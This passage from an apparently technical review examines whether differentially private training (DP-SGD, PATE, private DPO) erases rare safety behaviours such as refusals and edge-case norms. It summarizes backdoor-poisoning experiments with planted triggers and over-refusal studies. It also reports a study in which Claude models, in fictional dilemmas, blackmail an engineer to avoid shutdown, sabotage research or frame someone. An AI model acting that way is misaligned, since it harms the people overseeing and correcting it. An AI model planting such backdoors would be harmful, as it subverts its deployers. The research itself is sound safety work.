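A nonzero δ weakens the limit further. Under pure DP, no number of records can reduce the cost to exactly zero, but with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the corresponding formula no longer rules out zero cost once there are 13 records.

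Ma and colleagues also attacked two older kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the quantity being minimized and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks worked once they altered enough records, but did less damage than the theory allows. Noor and colleagues found the same kind of gap between theoretical limit and observed effect with the phone numbers they planted. So if a model trained at ε = 1 or above fails to learn a refusal from a few dozen examples, the cause is the training algorithm, not the definition of DP.

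### The best case under DP-SGD

A simple calculation shows how many examples DP-SGD needs under ideal conditions. Assume that all k examples have gradients pointing in the same direction, and that each gradient is at least as long as the clipping limit C throughout training. Each example enters a batch with probability q and then contributes C. Over T steps, the examples together push the model by an expected

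k · q · T · C

The noise along this direction has a typical size of σC in each step. It is independent from step to step and partly cancels itself out, so over T steps it grows only to

σ · C · √T

Dividing the first by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

k · q · √T / σ

The clipping limit and the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) cancel out of the signal-to-noise ratio because both scale the signal and the noise equally.

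With 1% of the data in each batch, 1,000 steps and σ = 1, the ratio of contribution to noise is about 0.32k for k examples. With three examples the ratio is about 1, and the noise still pushes the model the wrong way overall in about 16% of training runs. With ten it is about 3, and that happens in roughly one run in a thousand. For VaultGemma, the earlier estimates of 4C for the contribution and 194C for the noise give a ratio of about 0.02k, so an identical lesson would have to appear in about 50 sequences to reach a ratio of 1 and about 150 to reach 3.

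A developer can't improve the ratio much by tuning, because the total privacy budget ε also grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ under the accounting method of Abadi and colleagues. At a fixed ε, each example therefore adds a nearly fixed amount to the ratio, and halving ε roughly doubles the number of examples needed. The ratio depends on the number of examples rather than their share of the data, so adding a million ordinary records while keeping ε the same hardly changes it for the rare behavior. When σ falls well below 1, ε rises much faster than the ratio, so reducing the noise that far is a poor tradeoff.

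Real thresholds are higher, partly because different examples' gradients don't all point in the same direction. The gradients of 100 examples add up to a length of 100C if their directions are identical, but only 10C if they are unrelated. If their average cosine similarity is 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the length is 33C. Refusals to help with nerve agents and with forged prescriptions probably produce somewhat similar gradients, but much less similar than those from a hundred copies of one sentence.

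Training on other examples can also weaken a refusal behavior. A model that should decline a question about toxins has usually trained on many chemistry questions that it should answer. Until it can tell the two kinds apart, each helpful answer it trains on makes it less likely to decline, and clipping lets each of these answers affect the model as much as a refusal does.

Even without noise, clipping also limits how far a few examples can move the model in total. If one record in 10,000 shows a behavior, those records can move the model at most one ten-thousandth as far as the whole dataset could if every gradient had the maximum clipped length and pointed the same way. A higher learning rate raises this limit but also amplifies the noise. The limit depends on the behavior's share of the data, so the million ordinary records would do some harm after all.

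Finally, gradients shrink as the model learns. Ramesh and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio in different layers during private fine-tuning and found that it fell over time. Their plots suggest that clipping is most harmful early in training, when gradients are large, and noise is most harmful later.

The calculation can also overestimate how many examples a behavior needs. If a model is already close to declining a request, a small update may be enough. Refusals of related requests also change the model in partly the same direction, even if k doesn't include them.

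### How many records it takes to plant a behavior

The best counts of how many examples a behavior needs come from research on data poisoning. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that DP also gives a model some resistance to poisoned data. An attacker who wants to plant a behavior with a few altered records faces much the same problem as a developer who wants to teach a rare refusal, so failed attacks are evidence about the developer's chances.

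Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on a language model in *AMULET*, which presents a software library for measuring how a defense against one risk affects other risks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to label 67,349 short texts as positive or negative. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In some of the texts, they inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random position and set the label to one chosen in advance. This creates a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The attack succeeds on a test sentence if adding "cf" makes the model give the chosen label. They ran each version five times.

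| Altered records | Share of data | Success without DP (%) | Success at ε = 8 (%) | Success at ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Without DP, the model needed somewhere between 6 and 67 records to learn the trigger reliably. With DP, it needed somewhere between 673 and 3,367, at least ten times as many. This difference was hard to detect from overall accuracy. With 67 altered records at ε = 8, the planted behavior almost disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary sentences was less than 2 points below the non-private model's.

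Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by group privacy, which protects less as the number of records grows. This fits the overall trend but not the specific numbers. At ε = 1, the guarantee stops being a useful limit at about five records, yet DP-SGD still suppressed the behavior at 67. Raising ε from 1 to 8 should also have increased the signal-to-noise ratio substantially, but with 673 records it raised success by less than 5 points, possibly because noise was not the main obstacle. The paper doesn't report the noise multiplier, batch size or number of steps for the private runs, so we can't calculate the ratio to check.

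A trigger is easier to learn than a refusal in some ways and harder in others. It is easier because "cf" is the same in every altered record and always leads to the same label, so the records' gradients point in similar directions. Refusals vary in wording and subject, and the model has to recognize new requests that share no fixed string with the old ones. A trigger is harder because nothing in the model's previous training supports it, and many of the altered records contradict the other 99% of the data, in which the label depends on the meaning of the sentence. A trigger is therefore a poor proxy for an ordinary refusal, which resembles others the model has learned, but a reasonably close one for a rule that reverses the usual advice in one rare medical emergency.

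The tests also measure different things. Amulet's model chooses between two labels, whereas a chatbot has to write an answer. A chatbot can also learn to refuse only partially, for example by opening with a warning and then giving the instructions anyway.

### Is it the clipping or the noise?

Researchers disagree about whether the clipping or the noise in DP-SGD suppresses planted behaviors. This matters to developers because a larger privacy budget lets them add less noise but doesn't change the clipping.

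The case for clipping comes from Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. In one test they laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses and labeled the result "dress". In another they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the pictures and labeled them all "coat". The poisoned examples had longer gradients than the clean ones, and their gradients pointed in a different direction. When they added 100 of the blended pictures to the training data of an already trained model, the difference in length grew, because the model had already learned the clean pictures. The same applies when a developer adds a new rule to a trained model, so clipping shortens the gradients of that rule's examples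 the most.

Hong and colleagues then trained with DP-SGD and found that it helped even at settings that gave no meaningful privacy. It halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example to change how the model labels one chosen picture. When the attacker could use many poisoned examples, DP-SGD only raised the number needed for the attack to succeed. If tiny amounts of noise are enough for this protection, most of the protection must come from clipping.

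In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found that the amount of noise also affects how well a backdoor works. They put a small patch on pictures from one class of CIFAR-10 and relabeled them as another class. With the clipping limit held at 1.2, more noise made the backdoor less successful but also lowered accuracy. Changing the clipping limit while holding the noise constant also had a large effect, but its direction depended on the learning rate and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).

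Razmi and colleagues found one exception to the general pattern. With a low learning rate, a lot of noise and a small clipping limit, the backdoor did comparatively well even though the model learned little else. They suspect that under these settings the model can hardly learn what ordinary pictures look like but still picks up a striking pattern that repeats exactly. If so, refusals that all use the same wording might survive harsh private training better than varied ones, though the model might also use that wording in the wrong places.

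Their counts agree fairly well with Amulet's. At ε = 1, DP-SGD almost completely suppressed the backdoor as long as the patch was on no more than 10% of the class, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The protection weakened with more altered pictures. At ε = 2, they could still limit the backdoor's success rate to 1% with 10% of the class altered, with 88.7% accuracy compared with 91.2% without DP.

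They also tested PATE, a private method that doesn't need clipping. PATE splits the private data among many "teacher" models, then trains a "student" model on the teachers' noisy majority votes. It suppressed the backdoor best with no noise, when the student trained only on votes where nearly all the teachers agreed. In their CIFAR-10 setup, with 200 teachers and a threshold of 180 votes, at least 180 teachers have to learn the planted behavior before it can reach the student. If altered records are split among the teachers at random, it takes about 460 of them for 180 teachers to get at least one each. A refusal learned from rare examples would have to meet the same threshold, so replacing DP-SGD with PATE is unlikely to preserve it.

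Jagielski and Oprea raised a more basic objection in 2021. According to Razmi and colleagues, they argued that DP itself is not a defense against poisoning and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. Waheed and colleagues report that Jagielski and Oprea also found that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. This objection concerns attacks that aim to lower accuracy. It is also a problem for developers, because a private model may fail to learn rare good examples and still be easier to damage with bad ones.

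Clipping and noise can both matter, as they did in the tests by Noor and colleagues, and the main limit depends on the settings. In Amulet's experiment, an eightfold larger privacy budget barely helped, which suggests that clipping was the limit. But in a test of invented facts described below, the noise level determined whether the model learned anything.

### Facts that private models fail to learn

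Ramesh and colleagues studied facts instead of triggers. They took 124 Wikipedia articles on AI products and related subjects, and 231 articles on science, none of which were in GPT-J's pretraining data. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles because DP works poorly on small datasets. They then fine-tuned GPT-J to write an article from its title. Another language model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article.

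| Version of GPT-J | Correct claims, AI topics (%) | Correct claims, science topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points on AI topics. At ε = 16, less than 1 point of that gain remained, and at ε = 8 the model did slightly worse than before fine-tuning. On science topics, both private versions kept more than a third of the gain, probably because GPT-J's earlier training data already included many of the concepts. All the differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except the one for AI topics at ε = 16.

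Some of this loss may come from the private models receiving fewer updates, rather than from clipping and noise. The ordinary model trained with batches of 8 and the private ones with batches of 4,096, so the ordinary model received almost 400 times as many updates. Private training needs large batches, so this is a real drawback of DP, but a developer could reduce it by paying for more computation.

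Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the better half, the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. In the worse half, the figures were 19% and 9%.

The private models wrote no less about what they had failed to learn, but they made up the content and often repeated the same invention. Asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, both private versions described a video game with weapons and types of enemies. The ordinary model at least described a scientific tool, though it wrongly said the tool generated molecular structures. A model that fails to learn a rare rule of conduct may likewise give a fluent wrong answer, with no sign that the rule is missing.

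The problem would not have shown up in perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts real text (lower is better). On many science topics, the model trained at ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the ordinary model but made fewer correct claims.

To find a cause, Ramesh and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. Private models spread probability over more tokens, and the spread grew as ε shrank. The order of the tokens stayed the same on topics from the original pretraining, where accuracy had hardly changed, but it shifted on the new topics, so wrong words sometimes ranked above right ones. A toy model that predicts each word from the one before it showed the same effect, producing more false statements as the researchers added more DP noise to its word counts. They also tried a version of DP-SGD that adds less noise to important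 parameters, but it didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and they found errors in the proof of its privacy guarantee.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B. On random older articles, VaultGemma scored 22.0% and the ordinary Gemma models scored between 26.6% and 29.3%. GPT-2 scored only 27.7% on the AI topics, although it had tied with VaultGemma on science. One likely reason is that thousands of web pages discuss ChatGPT and very few discuss topics like follicular drug delivery. VaultGemma seems to have learned about the topics that many sequences covered, as the signal-to-noise calculation predicts.

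### Repetition and noise in GPT-2

In their last experiment, Ramesh and colleagues directly measured how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact. They invented facts such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath" and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the right answer an average probability of at least 50%.

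Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At σ = 0.5 (ε = 30), it needed 60 repetitions per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned nothing even with 60.

The paper gives the number of repetitions the pretrained model needs at σ = 0.1 (ε = 1,311) as 30 in one sentence and 7 in another. The figure of 7 is more likely to be right, because it appears in a comparison with a randomly initialized GPT-2 that needed 30, and the two models would not differ if both needed 30. It also fits better with the results at σ = 0.5, where 30 repetitions were too few and 60 were enough. If the requirement is proportional to the noise, it should be between 6 and 12 at σ = 0.1.

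The dataset was tiny, so these thresholds are less alarming than they look, even though hardly anyone would call ε = 1,311 private. The frequencies add up to 116, and there were five facts at each, which makes 580 records. A fact that appeared 60 times made up more than a tenth of the data, so it was not rare. Private training failed as a whole at ε = 13, not just on rare facts.

With batches of 64, each record had a probability of about 0.11 of entering a batch, and 15 passes took about 136 steps. For 60 repetitions at σ = 1, the best-case formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 77, which should be plenty. But the formula covers noise in only one direction, and DP-SGD adds noise in every direction. In a model with 100 million trained parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, the total noise at σ = 1 has a length of about 10,000C, while the whole batch can contribute at most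 64C. The model therefore moves almost at random, and a small correct change in one direction can't make up for the disruption in all the others.

Large batches solve much of this problem. VaultGemma has ten times as many parameters, and its noise adds up to about 19,000C per step, but a batch of 518,000 sequences can contribute up to 518,000C. LoRA also helps by reducing the number of parameters that receive noise. The GPT-2 thresholds are therefore a poor guide for a company with a large dataset, which would do better to use Amulet's range of several hundred to a few thousand records. Those thresholds are more relevant to a hospital or a small firm that wants to fine-tune privately on a few hundred documents.

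The pretrained model's advantage probably carries over to larger datasets. At the lowest noise level, it needed about a quarter as many repetitions as the model with random parameters, if the figure of 7 is correct, and at ε = 30 only the pretrained model learned anything. The facts were invented, so pretraining had taught GPT-2 only the form of the sentence. A refusal can build on much more, such as knowledge of what a poison does, so a model that starts private safety training with that knowledge may need fewer examples than these experiments suggest.

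## Are safety behaviors really learned from rare examples?

Refusals of plainly harmful requests probably aren't rare in the sense that matters for private training. A language model can learn them from a few hundred examples, because the examples all teach nearly the same thing and the model already knows most of what it needs from pretraining. Other safety behaviors are learned from examples that have little in common, and private training is more likely to erase those. None of the studies behind these conclusions used DP, so applying them to private training is partly an inference.

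### How much safety data refusals need

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers, reworded them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers, most of which were refusals. Then they added between 100 and 2,000 of these instruction-answer pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three open models on the mixture.

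Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. General abilities hardly changed. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the exercise with four newer models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They combined 1,024 ordinary examples with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. They wrote each safety answer in three versions: a refusal sentence alone ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), the reasons alone, and both. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with. The harmful prompts come from the AdvBench test, and the harmless ones, which only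 sound dangerous, come from XSTest.

| Safety examples | Harmful, sentence only | Harmful, reasons only | Harmful, both | Harmless, sentence only | Harmless, reasons only | Harmless, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 24 | 71 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 70 | 35 |

With 256 safety examples, all four models complied with at most 6% of harmful requests on AdvBench and on a second test. More examples did little to lower this rate and mostly made over-refusal worse.

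More varied or deliberately disguised requests are harder to refuse than direct ones, however. On four tests of such requests, Llama trained on 256 full refusals still complied with 11% to 27%. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar weakness when the wording changed much less. Models trained on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" complied more often with instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" than models trained on instructions did.

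These safety examples also made up a larger share of the training data than the planted trigger that DP suppressed in Amulet's experiment, which was in only 0.1% of records. In Kim and Kim's smallest mixture, one example in five was a safety example. Bianchi and colleagues' 500 safety examples were about 2.4% of their data, and their 100 were 0.5%. The two studies aren't independent, since Kim and Kim took their safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A few hundred examples is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many are needed for safety on direct requests of familiar kinds, but not for safety in general.

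### What refusals have in common

A few hundred examples would be close to the lower limit for learning an arbitrary trigger under differential privacy. Refusals may need fewer because examples of them reinforce one another.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 refusals on 100 topics, ten for each topic, and every clipped gradient has length C. For simplicity, suppose also that gradients within a topic are identical and those from different topics have a cosine similarity of 0.25. Each gradient is then the sum of a general part of length 0.5C, which all 1,000 examples share, and a topic-specific part of length 0.87C at right angles to it. The general parts add up to 500C, but the specific parts add up to only 8.7C for each topic.

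DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in both directions, so the general lesson, to decline, stands out from the noise almost 60 times as clearly as the lesson about any one topic. If the similarity between topics is only 0.04, it still stands out about 20 times as clearly. These numbers are invented, but they show why 1,000 examples can be plenty for learning a common habit but far too few for learning the distinctions within it.

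Experiments confirm that models readily learn features that refusals have in common. Kim and Kim gave a model 256 safety examples that contained reasons but no refusal sentence, then restored that sentence in the roughly 51 examples that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance also fell for the other four chosen words. The effect wasn't entirely limited to the chosen word, since compliance with questions about money dropped in every version, and each figure is based on only 50 questions. Still, roughly 51 examples that shared a word and a refusal sentence were enough to change the model's behavior.

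During pretraining, models already learn much of the rest of what they need to refuse harmful requests. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the prompts from the fine-tuning data, so the models trained only on answers. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each with an explanation, into 1,000 ordinary answers. No example showed the models which kind of request to refuse. The models still learned to refuse harmful requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on complete pairs, though they needed more refusal examples to do so. False refusals were about equally common in both groups.

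In another test, An and colleagues put four sample answers, one of them a refusal, in the prompts of pretrained models without fine-tuning them. The models handled both ordinary and unsafe requests about as well as when the prompt also included the requests those samples answered. The models could evidently already recognize many harmful requests and mainly had to learn how to respond to them, which is a much smaller change than learning an invented fact or a meaningless trigger.

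*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, also suggests that refusals share a mechanism. The direction is in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If one direction controls refusal on many subjects, examples about weapons can help a model learn to decline requests about fraud.

Later work separates refusal from the detection of harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the wrong answers to an interaction between features that detect harm and a single refusal feature (a feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept). Suppressing the refusal feature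 restored accuracy to 93%.

These results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, concern one model and one unusual form of withholding. But the separation matters for private training because every refusal in the data helps train the refusal mechanism, while detecting an unfamiliar kind of harm may depend on the few examples that show it, unless the model has already learned in pretraining why it is dangerous.

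### The line between refusal and over-refusal

Models can learn much of the distinction between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes without seeing a single example of a look-alike. This is surprising because the skill seems to depend on scattered examples. Knowing that it's fine to kill weeds doesn't obviously help with a question about killing a Python process, which just means stopping a program.

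Kim and Kim's safety examples were all harmful requests. Even so, the Llama model trained on reasons alone complied with 71% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 39% for the model also trained on refusal sentences. When the reasons named the requested action ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", compliance with the harmless prompts rose to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 5% or below.

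In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of improvement when they put the reasons before the refusal. They fine-tuned 15 models on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 safety examples. For Llama-2-70B, adding reasons written by GPT-4 raised compliance with harmless prompts from 64% to 96%, while compliance with harmful ones stayed at 0% to 1%. Apparently, the model could already distinguish the two kinds of request, and training on the reasons taught it to use that ability.

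Training with a fixed refusal sentence seems to encourage the model to react to risky-sounding words rather than the meaning of the prompt. Kim and Kim checked which words most affected Llama's answers to 79 harmless prompts. After training with refusal sentences, the most influential words were merely risky-sounding in 48 cases. After training on reasons alone, there were no such cases, and the model relied on meaningful parts of the prompt in 78. Even a harmless fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", lowered compliance from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, so repetition accounts for part of the problem.

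Private training could make a model more likely to learn this shortcut. A sentence that appears in every refusal should stand out from the noise, while reasons that differ from request to request are more likely to be lost. The model would still refuse, but it would be worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse. Razmi and colleagues found that an exactly repeated pattern can survive harsh private training, which gives this some support, though nobody has tested it on refusals.

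If it is right, a developer can't fix the problem just by adding more plain refusals, which made over-refusal worse even without DP.

### Edge-case norms and less common languages

An edge-case norm can be much harder to learn than a refusal because most of the training examples may show the opposite behavior. For example, the usual first-aid rule is not to move someone with a possible spinal injury, but there is an exception if the building is on fire. A dataset might have 5,000 examples of the rule and 20 of the exception.

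This exception is probably safe, because first-aid manuals and websites explain it and the model will have learned it in pretraining. A company's own rule about when a support assistant may discuss an account with the customer's relative is less safe. The rule may appear nowhere on the web, and its exceptions may not follow from anything else the model has learned. Feldman's argument about memorization applies most directly to cases like this.

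Refusals in languages with little safety data are a different problem. A refusal in Yoruba teaches the same general behavior as one in English, but the harmful request contains different words, and the model may have seen little Yoruba in pretraining. If the model represents the meaning of both requests in the same way, English examples could be enough to teach it to refuse in Yoruba. Otherwise, it has to learn from the few Yoruba examples, and DP limits how much it can learn from them.

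The safety data that Bianchi and colleagues assembled was in English, and Kim and Kim reused it, as did An and colleagues, so we can't tell from these experiments which is closer to the truth. Models had trouble going from questions to instructions even though the language and the harm stayed the same, which is a reason for caution.

### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

A norm doesn't need many examples of its own if the model applies what it has learned to situations that its training data never showed. The best evidence that models can do this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models act on their own and can reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations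 and didn't carry over well to these dilemmas.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 | 3 |
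| The same kind of data, in a larger amount | 85 | about 1 |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user about an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in situations nearly identical to the test helped only a little. Training on advice conversations worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas and used a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user faced the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test had not improved results on separate audits.

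Teaching a model about its intended character also helped. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to Anthropic's summary of another study from May 2026, a model that first learns the content of such a specification also generalizes better from later alignment training.

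Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks. An obscure norm usually has none, so a developer has no comparable way to tell which method teaches it.

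These results are encouraging for private training. If many varied examples teach one principle, the total number of examples matters, rather than the number that match a given situation. But the quality of the answers mattered too. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its advice to fit the constitution more closely, and when they skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. It is unclear whether a model can still learn from such subtle differences despite clipping and noise.

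There is also plenty of evidence that safety training stays narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic used the newer methods. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from inside Anthropic, so the newer methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

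Both sides can be right, because varied examples with good reasons can generalize to very different situations, while demonstrations without reasons often don't. A developer can't be sure in advance which will happen. When training doesn't generalize, each kind of situation needs its own examples, and DP suppresses the influence of those examples.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on behavior it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation well enough. That behavior is helpful for the first-aid exception, but for an AI that is about to be shut down, it may come from science fiction in which the AI fights back. Consistent with this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Pretraining can therefore work against a safety behavior, and private training would leave more of that influence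 in place.

### Which behaviors are most at risk?

The ranking below runs from the least to the most vulnerable behavior. It is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the safety examples themselves are trained on with DP-SGD at one fixed privacy budget.

| Behavior | What the examples share | Number of examples | Support from pretraining | Predicted vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
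| Declining plainly harmful requests in the main training language | Nearly everything | Hundreds to many thousands | Strong | Low |
| Following a broad principle, such as honesty, taught through varied examples with reasons | The principle, but not the situation | Often thousands | Mixed, sometimes negative | Low to moderate |
| Answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A habit of weighing reasons | Varies | Strong | Moderate |
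| Declining harmful requests in a language with little safety data | The act of declining, but not the words | Few | Weak if the language was rare in pretraining | Moderate to high |
| Following an edge-case norm that contradicts the usual rule | Very little | Often a few dozen | Weak or negative | High |

Plain refusals rate high on similarity, number of examples and support from pretraining, so they should survive any privacy budget that leaves the model useful for other tasks. An arbitrary edge-case norm rates low on all three and could disappear even at ε = 8, as the trigger in Amulet's experiment nearly did with 67 examples.

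Broad principles rank second because varied examples can reinforce one another, but pretraining sometimes conflicts with these principles, and the model may have to learn them from subtle differences between answers. Over-refusal ranks in the middle. The model usually knows enough to avoid it, but private training may favor the fixed refusal sentence over the reasons that would lead the model to use that knowledge.

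The position of refusals in less common languages is the least certain. If a model uses the same internal features to detect harm in every language, its English examples would protect these refusals too, and the refusals would belong near the top of the table. If it doesn't, they could be almost as fragile as the edge-case norms, and an English-only test would not reveal this.

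## What happens when the safety training itself is private?

Private safety training can teach a language model what most annotators prefer, but no study shows whether it also teaches norms that only a few examples contain. DP-SGD, which adds noise to every parameter it trains, has given mixed results. Newer methods add noise to far fewer numbers. The latest, PrivDPO, performs almost as well as ordinary training but protects only the annotators' choices, not the conversations they judged. Almost every study reports average scores, which can hide the loss of a rare norm.

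### Why preference data may need protection

A preference record contains a prompt, two answers and a choice between them, and the prompt may come from a real user. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's two years ago, who asks a chatbot about changing medication. The message contains no name, but very few people fit the description.

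An annotator's choice between two answers can be sensitive even when the prompt is public. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a choice on a political or ethical question may reveal the annotator's beliefs or group membership. They also show that ordinary DPO leaks some of these choices. Their attacker guesses that the annotator preferred whichever answer the training made more probable. On three datasets, training improved the attacker's success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points more on the training pairs than on new ones.

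The records that most need privacy protection may also be the ones a model needs to learn rare safety behaviors. A conversation about an unusual drug combination or a violent partner is hard to anonymize because few others resemble it, which also means the model has few other examples to learn the same behavior from.

Developers therefore have to decide how much of each record to protect. If they protect only the annotator's choice, nobody can tell what the annotator thought of the answer to the Parkinson's patient, but the patient gets no protection.

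### Noise in every parameter

In 2023, Wu and colleagues built the first private system for learning from human feedback, and it protects the whole record. Each training stage uses DP-SGD on its own share of the data, so no record uses the privacy budget twice. The reward model has to be private because its scores affect every batch when the language model trains to raise them. If the reward model were trained without DP, each batch would carry information about all the preferences, and the usual accounting for DP-SGD would no longer hold.

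Wu and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-2 on two tasks at ε between 1 and 8. In one, the models completed film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier rewarded a positive tone. GPT-2 Large's average reward rose from −0.24 to 3.20 at ε = 4, almost the 3.32 it reached without privacy. In the other, the models summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on 179,000 human comparisons scored the summaries. GPT-2 Medium's average reward rose from 0.11 to 0.92 at ε = 4, about half the gain it made without privacy. A positive tone is rewarded in every training example, while a good summary depends on the post, so the difference fits the pattern that private training preserves what examples have in common.

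Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, tried a better optimizer, DP-AdamW. It scales each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, after correcting for the added noise. They combined it with DPO, again protecting whole records, and used a separate reward model to score answers to 300 prompts about facts, reasoning, summarization and creative writing. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 1.88 at ε = 3 and 1.87 without privacy. With a very small budget, ε = 1, it was only 1.49, apparently worse than not using the preferences, since they report 1.60 for ε = 0, where the preferences have no influence.

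The good result at ε = 3 needs confirmation. The algorithm, as Chen and colleagues write it, clips the gradient of a whole batch to length C, so 256 examples together contribute no more than a single example can in DP-SGD. A large model seems unlikely to learn much that way. The paper also describes two methods of calculating ε.

Jiang and colleagues had far less success using DP-SGD with DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which contain 161,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. Even at ε = 16, one pass through the data lowered the DPO loss only from 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned nothing, to 0.688. Ordinary training lowered it to 0.62, so private training achieved about 7% of the usual improvement. The private model ranked 55% of test pairs correctly, against 64% for the ordinary one and 50% for guessing.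 Private training also took six times as long, because clipping requires a separate gradient for every example.

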